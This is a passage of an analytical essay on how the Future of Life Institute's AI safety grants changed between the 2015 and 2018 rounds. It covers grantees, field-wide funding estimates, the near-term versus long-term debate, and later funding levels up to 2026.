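Oxford, Stanford, Yale and Cambridge won five of the ten grants in 2018 and 54% of the money, up from 43% in 2015. But some of these affiliations are misleading. FLI listed Allan Dafoe at Yale, although he led the Governance of AI Program at Oxford. It listed José Hernández-Orallo at Cambridge but gave an e-mail address at the Polytechnic University of Valencia. Yale's 2015 grant, to Wendell Wallach, was for workshops run by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State.

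If Dafoe counts towards Oxford and Hernández-Orallo towards Valencia, Oxford and Stanford are the only institutions funded in both rounds. Together they then account for four grants and 43% of the money in 2018.

In 2015, seven awards, worth 11% of the money, went to independent nonprofits such as MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. No independent nonprofit won an award in 2018, when every winner had a university affiliation.

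### Why some grantees did not return

FLI published only the winners, so a 2015 grantee missing from the 2018 list may have been turned down or may never have applied. Some may not have needed to apply yet, because the 2015 round funded projects for up to three years and most began around September 2015.

Others had found different support. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. His group's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that tries to serve a person's goals without knowing at first what they are. Its acknowledgements list FLI alongside the new centre, a Berkeley research centre on driving and two US defence research programmes. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell also pushed for wording similar to FLI's in a National Science Foundation call for proposals.

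By 2018, Open Philanthropy had made grants to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer programme for gifted school students that Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 award had supported. Manuela Veloso, one of the two Carnegie Mellon grantees, became head of AI research at JPMorgan in 2018. The other, André Platzer, was still at the university.

### The Oxford-Cambridge centre and the survey of researchers

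The largest grant of 2015 created a center that the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) called the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The University of Oxford expected the money to make its Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest group working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

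The centre held one workshop on controlling advanced AI and another on policy, which covered international governance and surveillance. At the policy workshop, participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and then in global security. They also held a session with Open Philanthropy on ideas for large funders.

Dafoe's programme later worked on similar questions at the same institute. FLI does not mention the centre in its description of Dafoe's grant, so it is unclear whether the programme grew out of the centre.

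Measured by share of the money, the Future of Humanity Institute was the most important returning grantee. In 2015 Nick Bostrom, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who all worked there, led grants worth 28% of the total, including Cambridge's part of the centre. In 2018 Evans and Dafoe led grants worth 25%.

A second link is AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported that FLI's grant and a smaller one from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

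In 2016 Grace, Dafoe, Evans and two colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and published the results the next year as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Dafoe's grant abstract cites the same figure from an unnamed survey, which is almost certainly this one. The survey took place during Grace's grant, but the summary of that grant does not mention a survey, so FLI may not have funded it.

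### Later careers

Some of the best-known later work by 2015 grantees came from people with small awards. Long Ouyang received $99,750 to study how a computer can work out what a user means from an incomplete request. For example, a program that takes instructions literally might answer "a" when asked for a word that starts with "a". Ouyang and Christiano both later worked at OpenAI, and Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

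Ouyang was first author and Christiano a co-author of a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Developers have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers still cite the paper in work on learning from experts, such as *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026).

Percy Liang stayed at Stanford and became director of its Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large, general-purpose AI models. Steinhardt became a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a professor at Berkeley.

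Christiano and Steinhardt also influenced the second round without winning a grant in it. They co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four others, and FLI drew on the paper for its suggested topics.

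## What the change shows about the field's priorities

The narrower 2018 round may reflect a field that had itself turned towards AGI, with FLI following the researchers. Or FLI may have seen money and people going to the problems of existing AI, and funded AGI work to balance this.

### FLI's stated reason

The Future of Life Institute explained the change in its 2018 call. It wrote that AI safety had "expanded considerably" since the first round, with new institutions, research groups and possible funders. It said that many of these worked on immediate or fairly short-term issues raised by the wider use of present systems, and that "relatively few resources" went to the issues that would become crucial if researchers ever built AGI.

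People at FLI had complained of this imbalance before. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna was less concerned. While the second call was open, her article *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) compared the funding for the two kinds of work to "two growing pies" that hardly overlap.

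In both rounds FLI wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, but in 2018 this aim led to a narrower list of topics. Almost any research on safe AI qualified in 2015, but by 2017 some of the same subjects had other backers. For instance, the US defence research agency DARPA had a programme on explainable AI, and Open Philanthropy thought the publicity around FLI's first round might have contributed to it. DARPA's programme may be one reason why FLI funded work on explanation in 2015 but not in 2018.

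### Money for AGI safety, 2014 to 2017

The best figures for the period come from Seb Farquhar, who estimated the budget of each organisation in the field in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, which AI Impacts also published as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar counted organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and put their spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess".

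In 2014 almost all of this work took place at two institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two years later more than 50 organisations had programmes in AI safety. Companies had also begun to hire safety researchers. At the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of them new, and Farquhar thought OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. MIRI was still the largest group, with seven research fellows. Some of the industry growth came from several key researchers leaving nonprofits and universities, where they had cost much less to employ.

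Open Philanthropy's grants grew faster still. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to help launch Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, its largest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2017 it gave the Future of Humanity Institute $1,995,425 (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017), and in October it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). These three grants total $11.2 million, more than five times the money in FLI's second round, and Open Philanthropy made all of them before FLI opened its call for that round.

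Open Philanthropy's $30 million, three-year grant to OpenAI was larger than the three combined, but little of it counts as safety funding. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which gave its director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. At Farquhar's rough estimate of $300,000 a year per researcher, one and a half safety posts would cost $450,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI $10 million a year.

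This evidence favours the mirror reading. By December 2017, research on advanced AI was under way in several new places, and its funding had probably grown sixfold in three years. But FLI's claim was about relative resources, and Farquhar's estimates cover only one side of that comparison. They leave out near-term policy work, as well as research on verification or transparency by people who did not see themselves as working on AI safety. The estimates therefore show that funding for AGI safety grew, but not whether it grew faster than funding for the work they omit.

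### The growth of near-term research

There is no matching estimate for near-term work, so the evidence is indirect. The two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018, the year FLI dropped the related subjects of liability, privacy and jobs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that they had published 942 and 833 papers respectively by July 2025. AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own. The conferences don't show how much money went to near-term work, but their founding does support FLI's view that much of the new activity was near-term.

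FLI's choice of topics suggests the opposite. It built its 2018 list from suggestions by technical AI safety researchers. In May 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* compared the agendas of the leading groups, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. It judged the agenda FLI had used since 2015 to be the broadest, and the only one wide enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. FLI's second round dropped that breadth, except for governance. Marcus Hutter won a grant in that round two months after the review appeared.

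Each reading is therefore right about a different field. FLI was a counterweight to the wider field then studying the effects of AI on society, but it reflected the priorities of the much smaller group of researchers already worried about AGI, because it funded the kinds of problem they had said were important.

### FLI's share of the funding

FLI's influence on that smaller group fell sharply between the rounds. The 37 awards of 2015 were worth nearly four times what the whole field had spent in 2014. The money took months to reach researchers, so Farquhar assumed that grantees spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The table applies that schedule to the first round and spreads the second round's $2 million evenly over two to three years, the usual length of a grant. The 2024 figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grants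 updated in January 2025.

| Year | Money through FLI | Field total | FLI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.8–2.3 million | $6.6 million | 27–35% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $1.5–2.0 million | $10.5 million | 14–19% |
| Typical year of the 2018 round | $0.7–1.0 million | at least $10.5 million (assumed) | 6–10% at most |
| 2024 | about $5 million | $111 million | 4–5% |

The ranges for 2016 and 2017 depend on whether the Oxford-Cambridge centre counts as FLI's. The 2016 range can be checked against FLI's accounts, which record about $2.2 million in spending on AI research that year, or 33% of Farquhar's total. The third row is the least reliable because it relies on the assumption that the field's spending did not fall below the 2017 forecast. The 2024 total was also calculated differently, since it includes grants but not what AI companies spent on their own safety teams.

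Even allowing generously for error, FLI's share of the field's funding fell from about a third to less than a tenth. In 2015 FLI could shape what AI safety research was. By 2018 a similarly broad programme would have been smaller and less noticeable, so FLI had a practical reason to specialise, whatever it thought of near-term work.

### Lessons from the first round

FLI might also have narrowed its second call because of what it learned from the first. The fullest account of those results is the review that Open Philanthropy published after the projects had run for 18 months. It included FLI's totals of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but the workshop total counts events that grantees only attended. According to FLI, the grants themselves paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses.

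Open Philanthropy cared most about whether the grants had helped the field grow. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before joining Open Philanthropy, picked out four projects as especially likely to do so. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, which it would probably not have funded, and about eight grants to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these ratings because nobody had studied the projects in depth.

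About eight projects would have missed the cut without Open Philanthropy's money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of them had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, so the review does not support the idea that FLI had funded too many projects.

Open Philanthropy worried that researchers might relabel existing work as safety research, and a rule that every project must bear on AGI looks like a remedy. This worry is a more promising candidate for a lesson, but FLI had it before it had any results to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), which lists the first round's deadlines, includes a warning against "fishing for money", FLI's term for recasting an existing research programme to fit the call. FLI repeated the warning word for word in 2018.

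The remedy would also have been weak, because a researcher who can relabel a project as safety research can also add a paragraph calling it a stepping stone to safe AGI. Only half of the 2018 winners mentioned AGI or an equivalent in their public abstracts. The other half had not necessarily relabelled anything, but the rule let in work whose link to AGI outsiders cannot check.

FLI's staff read the review before it came out, so they knew its conclusions when they wrote the second call. They still gave a quarter of the money to governance, the area that had impressed Open Philanthropy least. They also kept yearly renewal decisions, despite the planning problems that one-year grants had caused. The second round did little to keep supporting the first round's researchers, as only two of its ten winners had led a grant before. AI Impacts had warned that many academic grants would end in 2018,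 leaving a "funding cliff", and had hoped that new FLI grants would fill the gap.

### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Both readings assume that research divides neatly into work on present AI and work on future AI. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was a poor use of attention. Baum had himself won a 2015 grant to study routes to superintelligence.

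*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected. Policies and research habits formed around today's systems may still be in place when much more powerful ones arrive, and people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by those who study long-term ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the labels apart. In their view, people who use them are mixing up four separate questions:

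- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects now or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or only very large ones?

All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. A current algorithm that treats people unfairly, for example, might entrench inequality for generations. The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey suggesting that it was far off. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who between them won grants in both rounds, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close.

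In this scheme's terms, FLI's 2018 rule selected projects by capability, but FLI's reason for the rule was how much would be at stake. Heather Roff's 2015 project on autonomous weapons was near-term by capability, because the weapons existed or were close, yet an arms race in them could have very large and lasting effects. A rule based on how extreme the effects could be could have kept that subject, whereas FLI's rule left it eligible only if the applicant could present it as a step towards safe AGI.

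The usual reply is that a funder has to limit what it supports. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, which introduces the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls trade-offs inevitable when money is limited and there are too few researchers. His 2015 grant was for studying such choices. In 2018 applicants asked for $47 million and FLI had $2 million. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that priorities differ and that it is useful to say so, but they object to the labels. Their objection doesn't count against FLI's decision to be selective, but it does show that FLI selected by a rough proxy. The proxy was practical because applicants can tell whether their work concerns AGI more easily than they can guess how a panel will score the size of a future harm.

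### How much ten awards can show

The award lists are weak evidence on their own. If each round's winners were a random draw from a large pool of fundable proposals, nine AGI projects out of 37 would be consistent with a true AGI share of about 12% to 41% in the pool, and five out of ten with a share of 19% to 81%. These ranges overlap so much that chance could account for the difference. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because review panels do not choose at random and FLI never published the losing proposals. The calls for proposals are better evidence of the change, since FLI set out its rules there in full.

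Those rules may also reflect the donor's preferences. Krakovna thought that backers such as Musk and Open Philanthropy were unlikely to pay for safety work that would not carry over to advanced AI. Musk's money did pay for research on jobs and liability in 2015, so his preferences cannot be the whole explanation, but there is no public record of what he asked for in either round. After 2015, Open Philanthropy, the second funder, paid AI safety groups directly, and the grants to FLI that it listed were all for general support, none larger than $250,000. A change in one funder's call is therefore weak evidence of what the field as a whole wanted, especially once that funder supplied less than a tenth of the money.

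### The balance in 2025 and 2026

Funding for research on the risks of advanced AI has since grown well beyond what FLI could have offered. The 2024 total of $111 million is about 17 times Farquhar's figure for 2016, though the two were calculated differently. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million of the 2024 total, or 57%, so the field now relies on one funder more heavily than it relied on FLI in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page reports that it has given more than $450 million in this area through over 320 grants.

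Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, offered roughly $40 million over five months. That is about 20 times FLI's 2018 round and six times its 2015 round. Individual grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the largest possible grant was more than twice the entire 2018 round.

The topics have changed as much as the sums. Most of the 21 research areas in the call concern large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They include ways to provoke a model into breaking its developers' rules, tests of whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims during training, and methods for reading what goes on inside it. Open Philanthropy set an especially high bar for a few areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the area closest to the theoretical work that FLI funded in both rounds. In 2018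 FLI required applicants to explain how their projects related to AGI. By 2025 Open Philanthropy noted that many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and it treated experiments on current models as preparation for it. As far as capabilities are concerned, the distinction between near-term and long-term research has largely disappeared.

The social divide has lasted longer. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 45% as safety, 46% as ethics and 9% as mixed, and 83% of collaborations stayed within one side. The divide is less sharp than this suggests, because 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both sides. Their "safety" category also includes robustness research, so the similar shares do not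 show that work on AGI has caught up.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether the two groups discuss each other's ideas. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers, and it classed 95% as not engaging substantively with the other field. Only 59 were serious attempts to connect the two fields.

FLI is now a much larger organisation but a small funder of research. It gave an estimated total of about $5 million in grants in 2024, based on the programmes it announced that year, and it supports doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers through fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin. It has more than 35 full-time staff and does a good deal of policy work, some of which concerns harms that people already report. In March 2026, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a statewide form for reporting harm from AI.
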